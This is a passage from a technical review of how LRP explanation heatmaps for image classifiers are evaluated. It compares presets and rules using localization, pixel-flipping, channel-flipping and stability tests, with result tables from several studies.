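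Rao and colleagues also put the same class in two opposite corners of the grid. Grad-CAM averages gradients over all positions, so it marked both corners, although only one could have affected the logit. LRP, gradient times input and integrated gradients scored almost perfectly, since no gradient or relevance flows along a connection that does not exist. DiFull therefore reveals a fault in Grad-CAM but can't help a user choose between LRP presets. As Rao and colleagues point out, a perfect score is only a minimum requirement, because the test doesn't check where relevance falls within the correct photograph.

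LRP's success in DiFull depends on how the network is implemented. Rao and colleagues show this by inserting a layer just before the dense layers. The new layer copies all the existing connections and adds two neurons. One holds the sum of all activations from the photographs that should have no influence, and the other holds the negative of that sum. Both feed the next layer with a weight of 1, so they cancel and the network's outputs don't change.

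Suppose a dense neuron receives +10 from its own photograph, while the two added neurons contribute +990 and −990, so the output is still 10. The z-plus rule excludes the −990 and divides relevance in proportion to the 10 and the 990, which assigns 99% to photographs that cannot affect the result. When Rao and colleagues tried their construction on VGG19, almost all the relevance moved to the disconnected photographs.

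In the same example, the z rule gives each of the two added neurons 99 times the original relevance, with opposite signs. Both pass it down to the same activations in the same proportions, so it cancels and the irrelevant photographs get none. Under the gamma rule with γ = 0.25, the positive contributions become 12.5 and 1,237.5, the negative one stays at −990, and the denominator is 260. After the two added neurons pass their relevance down, the irrelevant photographs have 247.5/260, or 95%, of the relevance. With γ = 0.01, they still get about half.

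This trick would not work on toolkit presets with an epsilon head if they treated the new layer as part of the head. But someone could add a similar pair of neurons among the convolutions, where the presets use z-plus, gamma or alpha-beta. A trained network is unlikely to contain such an exact pair, so the construction proves that these rules can assign relevance to pixels that don't affect the output, but not that they often do. A less extreme and more common case is merging batch normalization, a form of canonization that also leaves a network's outputs unchanged. Pahde and colleagues found that canonization often improved localization.

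### Is the object the right target?

All tests with boxes or masks assume that a good explanation lies on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues reason that an ideal network would base its prediction on the object alone, and that a good explanation would reflect that. But real networks also learn from the surroundings. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection* (2023) describes a network that used a hurdle to outline a horse, even though its task was to find the horse's exact pixels. An image classifier does not have to locate the object, so its training does even less to discourage the use of context.

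Developers of LRP had earlier used almost the same measurement to judge the network rather than the explanation. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) added up relevance inside and outside the bounding box to measure how much a classifier depends on context, which assumes that the explanation is correct. A localization test instead assumes that the network relies on the object. A low share of relevance inside the box could therefore mean either that the network relies on context or that the explanation is wrong, and another test is needed to tell which.

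The best defence of these tests is that they compare methods on the same network and the same photographs, so the network's reliance on context can't by itself produce a difference between two presets. But a higher score is an improvement only up to the true share of the evidence that lies on the object, which nobody knows. If that share is 60%, a heatmap that puts 80% of its relevance on the object understates the context. The occlusion check suggests that the share is high on average for CaffeNet and VGG-16, so a very low score, such as that of uniform z on ImageNet, is probably a fault. The check is much less useful for deciding whether 0.714 is better than 0.690.

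Bounding boxes also include background around the object, and relevance that falls there counts as correct. Pixel masks avoid this. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports mask scores of 0.613 for an epsilon configuration on VGG-16 and 0.711 for a gamma configuration on ResNet-50, but cautions that agreement with a mask is not the same as faithfulness to the network.

Another objection is that a network may need only part of an object. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (2025) argues that heatmaps do not match object outlines because they emphasize the regions that distinguish a class, whereas an outline has to include the whole object. How much this matters depends on the score. A heatmap with all its relevance on a dog's face gets a perfect inside-total ratio but would score lower on rank accuracy, which requires the most relevant pixels to fill the entire mask.

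Mosaics weaken the assumption, since relevance anywhere in the correct photograph counts, including on the background. But the test still depends on the other photographs containing no evidence for the class. Arias-Duart and colleagues found exceptions among low-scoring Grad-CAM heatmaps. On a mosaic of peacocks and iguanas, some relevance for "peacock" fell on the round scale on an iguana's jowl, which resembles the eye-spots on a peacock's feathers. In another case, the network found little evidence for "classroom" in a classroom without tables. In both cases, the low score seems to reveal something true about the network, and Arias-Duart and colleagues recommend using such mosaics to look for biases.

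Rao and colleagues describe a similar case with two breeds of dog in one mosaic. The network had classified each photograph correctly on its own, with at least 99% confidence. When they covered parts of the mosaic, they found that the second dog affected the logit for the first dog's breed. A heatmap that marked both dogs would therefore be accurate, but it would score lower on the localization test.

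## Pixel-flipping tests

Pixel-flipping tests a heatmap against the network's own behavior, without assuming that the network relied on the object. The results for composites are mixed. In the most direct comparison, uniform rules beat the EpsilonGammaBox composite on VGG-16, but the composite won on ResNet-50. The composite also came first on VGG-16 when the researchers removed patches instead of single pixels, so the ranking depends partly on what the test removes.

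### Uniform rules against a composite

That comparison is in *Playing the Network Backward* (May 2026), which mainly presents a new theory that treats the backward pass as a two-player game. The players trace paths from the logit down to the pixels, choosing one input at each neuron and swapping turns at negative weights. If they choose at random in proportion to the contributions, the weighted paths that reach a pixel add up to its relevance under the alpha-beta rule.

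The theory also suggests new rules. The most important one adds a temperature τ and raises each contribution to the power 1/τ before sharing relevance. Setting τ = 1 changes nothing, while τ = 0.5 turns contributions of 3 and 1 into 9 and 1, so the larger one gets 90% of the relevance instead of 75%.

The researchers compared this method with existing ones on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They used 565 ImageNet photographs from 50 classes, with pixel masks of the objects. For pixel-flipping, they ranked pixels by absolute relevance and replaced about 1% of the image at a time with its average colour. The score is the average logit over the first fifth of the curve. In a second test, they removed patches 39 pixels wide, ranked by total absolute relevance, and averaged the logit over the whole curve. A lower score is better in both tests.

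The study's "LRP-ε" appears to be a uniform rule, since only ε varies and no composite is named. "LRP-γ" covers both Zennit's EpsilonGammaBox composite and the gamma rule in every layer. The researchers tried 7 settings of LRP-ε, 30 of LRP-γ (15 composite, 15 uniform) and 544 of the new method on 50 other photographs. For each method, they kept the setting that localized best and the one that did best on the two removal tests.

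These are the results for VGG-16. Localization is the share of absolute relevance inside the object's mask, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

| Method on VGG-16 | Chosen for | Localization | Pixel-flipping | Patch removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform epsilon, ε = 0.5 | localization | 0.613 | 8.61 (8.26–8.96) | 5.69 |
| Uniform epsilon, ε = 1 | removal tests | 0.639 | 8.17 (7.83–8.50) | 5.49 |
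| Composite, ε = 0.5, γ = 0.25 | localization | 0.601 | 10.07 (9.68–10.46) | 5.01 |
| Uniform gamma, ε = 0.25, γ = 0.1 | removal tests | 0.615 | 7.89 (7.56–8.23) | 5.08 |
| Uniform alpha-beta, α = 2 | fixed | 0.619 | 9.49 (9.10–9.89) | 5.18 |
| New method, τ = 0.3 | localization | 0.685 | 9.64 (9.25–10.03) | 5.63 |
| Plain gradient | fixed | 0.522 | 10.96 (10.55–11.37) | 6.47 |
| Grad-CAM | fixed | 0.557 | 12.47 (12.01–12.93) | 5.64 |

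The paper's main text concludes that pixel-flipping favours LRP-ε on VGG-16. This holds for the settings chosen for localization, where the LRP-γ entry is the composite. With the settings chosen for the removal tests, using gamma in every layer scored slightly better than using epsilon in every layer, though their intervals overlap. The gap between these uniform rules and the composite is much larger, about two logit points.

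The composite in the table was tuned for localization, which could have lowered its scores. But when the researchers selected a method for the removal tests, they chose uniform gamma from options that included fifteen versions of the composite. The two LRP-γ rows differ in the first layer, the dense layers and the value of γ, so the table doesn't show which difference mattered.

On ResNet-50, the composite won both selections:

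| Method on ResNet-50 | Chosen for | Localization | Pixel-flipping | Patch removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform epsilon, ε = 0.5 | localization | 0.603 | 5.14 (4.99–5.28) | 4.32 |
| Uniform epsilon, ε = 2 | removal tests | 0.637 | 4.91 (4.76–5.05) | 4.28 |
| Composite, ε = 0.5, γ = 2 | localization | 0.711 | 4.53 (4.38–4.68) | 3.94 |
| Composite, ε = 0.5, γ = 0.5 | removal tests | 0.700 | 4.43 (4.28–4.59) | 3.93 |
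| Uniform alpha-beta, α = 2 | fixed | 0.693 | 4.71 (4.56–4.86) | 4.02 |
| New method, τ = 0.9 | localization | 0.719 | 4.70 (4.55–4.85) | 4.05 |
| Plain gradient | fixed | 0.481 | 5.91 (5.78–6.04) | 5.03 |
| Grad-CAM | fixed | 0.664 | 6.15 (6.03–6.26) | 4.34 |

EpsilonGammaBox clearly outperforms uniform epsilon on every measure. However, it applies the gamma rule to 52 of ResNet-50's 54 weighted layers, so this is mostly evidence for gamma over epsilon and only weak evidence for mixing rules.

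Neither table includes the preset with its default settings. Zennit's default ε is 10⁻⁶, but the smallest value the researchers tried in the composite was 0.1. The best-performing values were large. With ε = 2, a neuron with a pre-activation of 1 passes on only a third of its relevance, so the epsilon rule is far from gradient times input. Several of the best-performing values, including ε = 2 for uniform epsilon on ResNet-50 and ε = 0.5 in the composites, were the largest the researchers tried, so larger ones might do better.

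The new method shows how far localization and pixel-flipping can diverge. On VGG-16 it had the best localization score, 0.685 against 0.613 for uniform epsilon chosen the same way, but it lost to uniform epsilon on pixel-flipping. On the vision transformer, the researchers varied only the temperature, starting from the setting that did best on the removal tests:

| τ | Localization (higher is better) | Pixel-flipping (lower is better) |
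|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.705 | 7.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.665 | 7.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.549 | 6.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.467 | 7.25 |

A low temperature τ concentrates relevance on a few patches of the object. This raises the localization score but gives too little weight to other parts of the image that affect the logit. Choosing τ by localization alone would select the setting with the worst pixel-flipping score in the table.

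AttnLRP had the best (lowest) pixel-flipping score on the transformer, 6.12. It is an LRP method that assigns different parameters to convolutions, dense layers and attention. Using the gamma rule in all the dense layers scored 6.40, and using the epsilon rule uniformly scored 6.76. AttnLRP also has its own way of propagating relevance through attention, so its better score does not show that mixing rules helped.

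### Single pixels and patches

On VGG-16, the composite ranked last among the LRP rules when the researchers removed pixels and first when they removed patches. Its lead over uniform gamma in the patch test is small relative to the scores' intervals of about ±0.2, but its lead over uniform epsilon is not.

The plain gradient scored better than Grad-CAM at the pixel level and worse at the patch level, on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, possibly because gradient heatmaps are noisy and their top pixels are scattered over the picture. Replacing those pixels with grey creates specks with false edges all over the object, which can lower the logit quickly even if most of the pixels had little effect on the original prediction. Grad-CAM's top pixels form one smooth blob, and covering it leaves the rest of the object intact.

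Pixel-flipping therefore gives scattered heatmaps an advantage. Removing patches eliminates this advantage, because every method then removes the same square shapes. Noisy patches can also distort the ranking. A patch with relevances of +5 and −5 has an absolute total of 10, so it ranks above a patch with a single +4, even though its net contribution is zero. Uniform epsilon leaves more of this noise in the heatmap than the composite does.

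A random ranking would be a good control. Its top pixels are also scattered, so it would show how much of the fall comes from the specks alone. The study's results don't include one, and it is therefore unclear how much of uniform epsilon's advantage over the composite on VGG-16 comes from choosing better pixels.

### Keeping the top pixels

In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) reversed the test. They kept only the top-ranked pixels, blacked out the rest and counted how often the network still chose the right class. They argue that removing pixels leaves a hole whose shape can influence the network. But pixels kept on a black background also form a shape, so their version has a similar problem.

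The tests compared only uniform rules. On VGG-16 and VGG-19, with 2,000 images from a synthetic version of ImageNet, the epsilon rule did worst. With 25% of the pixels kept, accuracy was only about 2.5%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The remaining comparisons left out the epsilon rule.

This seems to contradict the 2026 study, in which uniform epsilon was among the best methods on VGG-16. One difference is the size of ε. In earlier experiments, Nyiri and Gibaru used 0.01 and 0.001, which make the epsilon rule almost the same as the z rule. If they used similar values here, their heatmaps would be much noisier than those with ε = 1. The other difference is that scattered pixels now lower the score, because an image with a quarter of its pixels spread as dots over a black background is unlike anything the network saw in training.

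Their own method, R-LRP, did best in these tests. It drops the denominator that normalizes each neuron's contributions:

$$R_j \propto \sum_k a_j w_{jk}\, R_k.$$

They present this as a rule with no parameter to tune. In a network like VGG-16, however, it is essentially the epsilon rule with an extremely large ε. When ε is much larger than every pre-activation, the denominator $z_k + \varepsilon$ is nearly the same for all active neurons, and a constant factor doesn't change the ranking. The worst and best methods in the comparison are therefore the same rule, with ε close to zero in the worst and very large in the best. This fits the 2026 study, which also arrived at large values of ε.

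R-LRP does not conserve relevance in the usual sense. Leaving biases aside, a neuron with a pre-activation of 10 passes on a fraction of its relevance a hundred times as large as a neuron with a pre-activation of 0.1 does. Neurons with large pre-activations dominate the heatmap, which makes it more compact. On a cat-and-dog classifier built on VGG-16, where guessing would give about 50% accuracy, R-LRP reached 81% with 15% of the inputs kept, compared with 62% for the next best rule.

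On ResNet-50, Nyiri and Gibaru found that the epsilon rule overflowed unless ε was above 1, and that the gamma rule also gave very bad results. The overflow may come from their formula for the epsilon rule, which, as printed, adds $\varepsilon$ to the denominator without matching the sign of $z_k$. A neuron with a pre-activation of −0.01 then has a denominator of zero when ε = 0.01. In a ResNet, neurons with negative pre-activations can receive relevance, which also makes the plain gamma rule unstable there. The 2026 study included ε = 0.01 on ResNet-50 and reported no undefined scores.

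Keeping only the top-ranked pixels tests whether they are sufficient for the prediction, and removing them tests whether they are necessary. Suppose a network can recognize a cat from either its face or its tail. A heatmap that marks only the face does very well when the evaluator keeps the marked pixels, since the face is enough. When the evaluator removes them, the heatmap does poorly, because the tail remains and the logit hardly changes.

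### The replacement value

The colour that replaces a removed pixel can decide which rule wins. A small example with the z rule and the box rule shows this. Suppose an image has two patches with values between −2 (black) and 2 (white), where 0 is the average colour, as it is after the usual ImageNet preprocessing. The logit is

$$f = 5x_1 + 2x_2, \qquad x_1 = 0.2, \quad x_2 = 1,$$

so it equals 3. The z rule gives the patches relevances of 1 and 2, and ranks patch 2 first. The box rule compares (0.2 + 2) × 5 = 11 with (1 + 2) × 2 = 6, which gives 1.94 and 1.06, so it ranks patch 1 first. The table shows the logit before any removal, after one and after both:

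| Replacement | z rule (patch 2 first) | Box rule (patch 1 first) |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 3, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 0 |
| Black | 3, −3, −14 | 3, −8, −14 |

The z rule does better, with a faster fall in the score, when patches are replaced with the average colour, and the box rule does better when they are replaced with black. Neither heatmap is wrong. Each rule does best when the replacement matches its own reference, which is zero (the average colour here) for the z rule and, for positive weights, black for the box rule.

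The 2026 study replaced flipped pixels with the average colour of each photograph, which is usually close to zero after preprocessing. This choice favours uniform epsilon and gamma over a composite with the box rule at the input, and may explain part of the composite's poor result on VGG-16. It can't be the whole explanation, because the composite performed better than the uniform rules on ResNet-50 with the same replacement.

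Black pixels may also change predictions even when they replace pixels with little relevance. Nyiri and Gibaru say they took the network's own top prediction as the correct class, so intact images should score 100%. With 99% of the pixels kept, however, VGG-16 scored only about 90%. They attribute this to the network's ordinary error rate, but that shouldn't affect the score if the target is the network's own prediction. If they did score the images this way, blacking out the 1% of pixels with the least relevance changed about one prediction in ten.

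### Signed and absolute ranking

The 2026 study and the ImageNet tests by Nyiri and Gibaru ranked pixels by absolute relevance, so pixels with strong evidence against a class ranked high. Region perturbation usually ranks by signed relevance, which puts those pixels last. The choice of ranking matters most for rules that produce a lot of negative relevance.

Suppose four patches contribute +4, +2, +1 and −3 to a logit of 4, and removing a patch takes away its contribution. Heatmap A assigns each patch its true contribution. Heatmap B assigns them 1.2, 1.8, 0.8 and 0.2. Like a z-plus heatmap, B has no negative values, and it ranks the top two patches in the wrong order.

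| Heatmap | Ranking | Logit after each removal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | signed | 4, 0, −2, −3, 0 | −0.2 |
| B | signed | 4, 2, −2, −3, 0 | 0.2 |
| A | absolute | 4, 0, 3, 1, 0 | 1.6 |
| B | absolute | 4, 2, −2, −3, 0 | 0.2 |

Lower is better, so heatmap A beats heatmap B with the signed ranking but clearly loses with the absolute one, even though A is exactly right. The absolute ranking removes A's −3 patch second, which pushes the logit back up. This can't happen with heatmap B because it has no negative relevance. An absolute ranking therefore tends to favour z-plus and similar rules, and uniform epsilon achieved its strong results on VGG-16 despite this bias.

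A signed ranking also has a weakness, as the cat-and-dog test shows. When Nyiri and Gibaru kept pixels in order of signed relevance, highest first, accuracy rose sharply once they kept more than 80%. The last pixels restored have the most negative relevance, so if they had counted against the class, restoring them should have lowered accuracy. Nyiri and Gibaru conclude that pixels with negative relevance also matter to the decision. The signs may instead have been wrong for this test, because a pixel that lowers the logit compared with the average colour can raise it compared with black.

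When only a few pixels were kept, accuracy on the cat-and-dog images was lower with an absolute ranking than with a signed one. Similarly, keeping the top two patches of heatmap A gives a logit of 6 in signed order but only 1 in absolute order.

Studies that report pixel-flipping scores should therefore state how they rank pixels, what they replace them with, and how many they remove at each step. The region-perturbation scores of Pahde and colleagues, for example, can't be compared directly with those in the tables above.

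### How large gamma and beta should be

*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, a 2026 conference paper, includes flipping curves for different values of γ and β, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It tests ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-S (a convolutional network) and SwinV2-T (a vision transformer). For all three models, the curves got worse when γ was too low or β too high.

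Both settings let relevance of opposite signs build up. Under the alpha-beta rule, the total absolute relevance can triple at each layer with β = 1 but can't grow with β = 0. These limits don't depend on the size of the weights. Doubling all the weights into a neuron would double the gradient, but it also doubles both the contributions and the totals they are divided by, so the shares stay the same apart from the effect of a bias or stabilizer.

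Some users average heatmaps over many altered copies of an image to reduce noise. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* derives constants that govern how quickly such an average converges. These constants depend on the size of the weights for gradients and the epsilon rule, but not for the alpha-beta rule.

The right γ varies widely between networks. For a SwinV2-T heatmap for "tricycle", the researchers describe γ = 10 as too low and γ = 1,000 as appropriate, while Zennit's default is 0.25. The bound they prove for the gamma rule may explain why. It requires the negative contributions to each neuron to total less than $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times the positive ones, which allows a negative-to-positive ratio of about 3.2 for γ = 10 and about 32 for γ = 1,000. In VGG-16, a neuron receives relevance only if its output is positive, so its negative contributions can't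 exceed the positive ones unless the bias makes up the difference. Most dense layers in a transformer have no ReLU after them, so a neuron can receive relevance even when its negative contributions are far larger.

Depth probably matters too, since noise from the z rule grows with every layer. In the 2026 game-theoretic study, the best settings for the removal tests used γ = 0.1 on VGG-16 and γ = 0.5 on ResNet-50. But the value isn't settled even for VGG-16, where Maess and colleagues got their best pixel-flipping score at γ = 0.3. Anyone applying a gamma composite to a new network should try several values instead of relying on the default.

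These curves help choose γ and β within a rule, but they do not compare a composite with a uniform version of the same rule.

### Flipping channels instead of pixels

A larger γ is not always better. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) found that the z-plus rule, which the gamma rule approaches as γ grows, did worse than the gamma rule. They studied two segmentation networks (UNet and DeepLabV3+) and two object detectors (YOLOv5 and YOLOv6).

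Dreyer and colleagues removed channels inside the network instead of pixels. A channel is the output of one convolutional filter over the whole image, and it may respond to something recognizable, such as fur or wheels. In the first test, they added up the relevance in each channel, set the most relevant channels to zero one after another and measured how far the output fell. In the second, they started with every channel at zero and restored the most relevant ones first. They repeated both tests in about 20 layers of each network, on 100 predictions.

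The table gives the score for removing channels and then the score for restoring them. Higher is better.

| Rule | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-plus | 4.57, 4.96 | 2.52, 2.62 | 1.85, 2.46 | 1.20, 1.65 |
| gamma | 4.90, 5.54 | 2.78, 2.75 | 2.02, 2.60 | 1.34, 1.72 |
| epsilon | 4.32, 5.18 | 3.24, 3.27 | 2.39, 2.78 | 1.45, 1.37 |
| Plain gradient | 4.81, 5.65 | 3.66, 3.77 | 1.81, 2.38 | 1.09, 1.19 |

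Gamma beat z-plus in all eight comparisons, though some of the gaps were small. Gamma was also noisier, in that a channel's relevance varied more between images of the same class than with z-plus (0.66 against 0.47 on UNet, and 0.56 against 0.39 on YOLOv6). Gamma also concentrated relevance on fewer channels. On UNet, 22% of the channels held 80% of the relevance, compared with 27% for z-plus. Dreyer and colleagues consider gamma a good compromise in most of their experiments.

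The epsilon rule beat gamma in five of the eight comparisons, including both on DeepLabV3+, which is built on a ResNet-50. Pixel flipping on ResNet-50 gave the opposite result, possibly because the two tests handle noise differently. Summing signed relevance over a whole channel lets positive and negative noise cancel before the ranking, whereas ranking single pixels by absolute relevance keeps the noise. Relevance also passes through fewer layers to reach a channel in the middle of the network than to reach the input.

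Zero is also a more natural replacement value for a channel than grey is for a pixel. In a ReLU network, a channel is zero wherever its feature is absent, so the layers above often receive zeros during training. Photographs with grey specks are much rarer in the training data.

A score based on the first few removals would also favour different rules from a score over the whole curve. Dreyer and colleagues observe that the gradient and the epsilon rule often produce the steepest change at first, while gamma and z-plus often do better once many channels have been removed. The gradient describes how the output responds to small changes, so it becomes a poor guide after large ones.

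Dreyer and colleagues found the most noise in the lower layers, which fits the reasoning behind composites. But the epsilon rule was also noisy in some higher layers, such as layer 20 of UNet. They warn that the usual practice of applying epsilon in higher layers and a more stable rule in lower layers may not always give stable explanations of individual channels.

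## Noise, stability and class sensitivity

A composite should reduce noise without giving every class the same heatmap. Pahde and colleagues tested two Zennit presets on both criteria. On most ImageNet networks, EpsilonPlus was almost as stable as uniform z-plus, and its heatmaps depended much more on the class. EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 produced more concentrated heatmaps but was less stable. But on Pascal VOC photographs, both presets were far less stable than uniform z-plus.

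### Two presets and uniform z-plus

Pahde and colleagues drew 50 ImageNet classes at random and used up to 640 photographs of each. They compared EpsilonPlus and EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 with uniform z-plus, which they list under its other name, Excitation Backprop. For region perturbation, they replaced patches with blurred copies. They did not test EpsilonGammaBox or the flat presets.

The table gives the scores after canonization. Higher scores are better for sparseness, region perturbation, rank accuracy and mass accuracy, while lower scores are better for average sensitivity and the random-logit test.

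| Network | Rule or preset | Sparseness | Region perturbation | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy | Average sensitivity | Random logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Uniform z-plus | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| VGG-16 | EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| VGG-16 | EpsilonPlus | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-18 | Uniform z-plus | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.97 |
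| ResNet-18 | EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-18 | EpsilonPlus | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Uniform z-plus | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | EpsilonPlus | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| DenseNet-121 | Uniform z-plus | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
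| DenseNet-121 | EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| DenseNet-121 | EpsilonPlus | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.48 |

The VGG-16 rows show the trade-off most clearly. Uniform z-plus is the most stable of the three, but its random-logit score of 1.00 means that the heatmap hardly depends on the class. EpsilonPlus differs only in the dense layers, where it uses the epsilon rule. This lowers the random-logit score to 0.54 and reduces stability only slightly, with sensitivity rising from 0.18 to 0.21. This is good evidence for using the epsilon rule in the head.

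EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 also changes the rule in the convolutions. Compared with EpsilonPlus, it raises sparseness from 0.62 to 0.84 but worsens sensitivity from 0.21 to 0.34. The region-perturbation score stays at 0.39, so the sparser heatmaps are no better at identifying the regions that affect the output.

On VGG-16, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 has the highest mass accuracy but the lowest rank accuracy, the other localization score, probably because it concentrates relevance on a few of the object's pixels. Those pixels raise the object's share of the total, but fewer of the object's other pixels rank near the top. Negative relevance may also raise the preset's mass accuracy, because the formula, as Pahde and colleagues print it, adds up signed values. A heatmap with +8 inside the box and +2 outside scores 0.80, and adding −1 outside raises the score to 0.89.

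Changing the rule in the single dense layer lowered the random-logit score from 0.97 to 0.70 on ResNet-18 and from 0.93 to 0.60 on ResNet-50. Sixt and colleagues found that a composite did not stop relevance from converging on ResNet-50. Both results can be right, because a similarity score falls when whole areas of the heatmap change in strength or sign, even if the details within those areas stay the same.

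EfficientNet-B0 is an exception to the usual ranking. EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 scores only 0.20 on region perturbation, below uniform z-plus at 0.27 and EpsilonPlus at 0.30. The order is the same on the larger EfficientNet-B4, where the scores are 0.13, 0.19 and 0.24. Pahde and colleagues conclude that α = 2 and β = 1 suit the EfficientNet family poorly. Depth alone can't be the reason, because the same preset did well on DenseNet-121, which has about 120 convolutions.

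EpsilonPlus was also more stable than uniform z-plus on EfficientNet-B0, with a sensitivity of 0.21 against 0.33. This difference may come from the activation function rather than the dense layer. EfficientNets use a smooth activation function instead of ReLU. Zennit's uniform z-plus preset, ExcitationBackprop, multiplies relevance by the function's derivative, whereas EpsilonPlus passes relevance through unchanged.

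The table has no error bars, so small differences, such as 0.29 versus 0.30 on ResNet-18, are hard to interpret. The differences in the random-logit score are much larger and appear on every network.

### Photographs with several objects

Pahde and colleagues repeated the tests on Pascal VOC 2012, where many photographs contain several kinds of object. They fine-tuned seven networks on its 20 classes and measured localization with pixel masks instead of bounding boxes. The table shows the scores for VGG-16 after canonization, with the ImageNet score first and the VOC score second in each cell.

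| Measure | Uniform z-plus | EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | EpsilonPlus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region perturbation | 0.36, 0.22 | 0.39, 0.27 | 0.39, 0.26 |
| Mass accuracy | 0.70, 0.34 | 0.77, 0.44 | 0.71, 0.40 |
| Average sensitivity | 0.18, 0.20 | 0.34, 0.53 | 0.21, 0.51 |
| Random logit | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.66, 0.64 | 0.54, 0.49 |

EpsilonPlus has a clearer advantage in localization on VOC, which matches the box tests by Kohlbrenner and colleagues. But its sensitivity more than doubles, while that of uniform z-plus hardly changes. The same happens on the other networks. EpsilonPlus scores between 0.45 and 0.51 on all seven networks, and uniform z-plus scores between 0.15 and 0.39.

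In a ReLU network, the two presets differ only in the dense layers, so the instability must come from using the epsilon rule there. In a ResNet, the only dense layer is the output layer. One possible cause is that the VOC networks make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, so the logit is close to zero when the predicted probability is close to one half. If the backward pass starts from 1, the epsilon rule divides the contributions by that logit. For example, contributions of +3 and −2.9 give a logit of 0.1 and shares of 30 and −29. If a small change to the photograph lowers the +3 to +2.8, the logit becomes −0.1 and the shares become −28 and 29, which reverses the signs in the heatmap.

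Pahde and colleagues don't discuss this result, and nobody seems to have tested the explanation. A larger ε would reduce the effect by keeping the denominator away from zero. Starting from the logit instead of 1 would remove the factor, because multiplying by the logit cancels the division.

### What canonization changes

The stability ranking depends on canonization. Without it, EpsilonPlus was more stable than uniform z-plus on VGG-16 (0.19 against 0.22), ResNet-18 (0.14 against 0.16) and EfficientNet-B0 (0.12 against 0.42). Canonization made uniform z-plus more stable on all three networks and EpsilonPlus slightly less stable.

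Canonization improved most other scores. On VGG-16, it raised the mass accuracy of EpsilonPlus from 0.64 to 0.71 and that of EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 from 0.65 to 0.77. On EfficientNet-B0, again an exception, it lowered the region-perturbation score of EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 from 0.29 to 0.20. The random-logit score rose in six of the twelve combinations of network and rule, fell in three and stayed the same in three. Pahde and colleagues attribute the rises to heatmaps that focus more on the object and therefore look more alike across classes.

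Canonization affected stability most on DenseNet-121, where sensitivity fell from 0.57 to 0.17 for uniform z-plus, from 0.65 to 0.28 for EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 and from 0.63 to 0.19 for EpsilonPlus. Before canonization, many heatmaps concentrated on small groups of pixels, and the low region-perturbation scores suggest those pixels had little influence on the prediction.

DenseNets also need a more elaborate canonization. In VGG and ResNet, batch normalization directly follows a convolution, so a canonizer can merge the two. In a DenseNet, batch normalization usually comes first, followed by a ReLU and then a convolution. The preceding convolutions feed many later blocks, each with its own normalization, so the canonizer can't merge the normalization into them. Pahde and colleagues therefore move the normalization past the ReLU and merge it into the convolution that follows.

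To see why this works, write batch normalization as $s(x-\mu)+b$, where $s$ is the scale. It equals zero at $t = \mu - b/s$, so it is the same as $s(x-t)$. For a positive scale,

$$\max\bigl(0,\; s(x-t)\bigr) = s\bigl(\max(x,t) - t\bigr).$$

The right-hand side applies a threshold at $t$, then normalizes. For a negative scale, the threshold must keep values below $t$ and replace the rest with $t$. Pahde and colleagues give the cut-off here as $-t$, which reproduces the original output only if $t$ is zero.

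The rewritten network gives the same outputs, but it can assign relevance to a channel that the original ReLU switched off. For example, if $s = 2$, $t = 4$ and $x = 3$, the original ReLU outputs 0 and the channel contributes nothing to the next convolution. In the rewritten network, the threshold outputs 4. If the original convolution weight is 1, the merged weight is 2, so the channel contributes +8 and the new bias cancels it with −8. The z-plus rule still treats the +8 as a positive contribution. The large improvement in the scores suggests that this side effect matters less than the problem canonization solves.

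Zero padding also complicates merging. Normalization does not shift the zeros that a convolution adds around its input, so the merged bias has to be smaller near the edges. In a small example by Pahde and colleagues, the bias is 1 in the corners, 2 along the edges and 4 in the middle. A standard convolution can't represent this because it has only one bias per filter.

### Choosing gamma by depth

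The presets use the same γ for every convolution to which they apply the gamma rule. Pahde and colleagues tested whether different depths need different values. They divided VGG-13 with batch normalization into four groups: convolutions 1 to 3, convolutions 4 to 7, convolutions 8 to 10, and the dense layers. They tried every combination of γ values from 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 10 across the groups, with and without canonization, for a total of 2 × 6⁴ = 2,592 settings.

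They report the effect of each group's γ averaged over all the values for the other groups:

- **Stability** depended mainly on γ in the three lowest convolutions. The other groups had no visible effect.
- **Class sensitivity** depended mostly on γ in the dense layers. The comparison between uniform z-plus and EpsilonPlus indicates that low values are better there.
- A high γ in the lowest convolutions reduced noise and was good for region perturbation, localization and sparseness.
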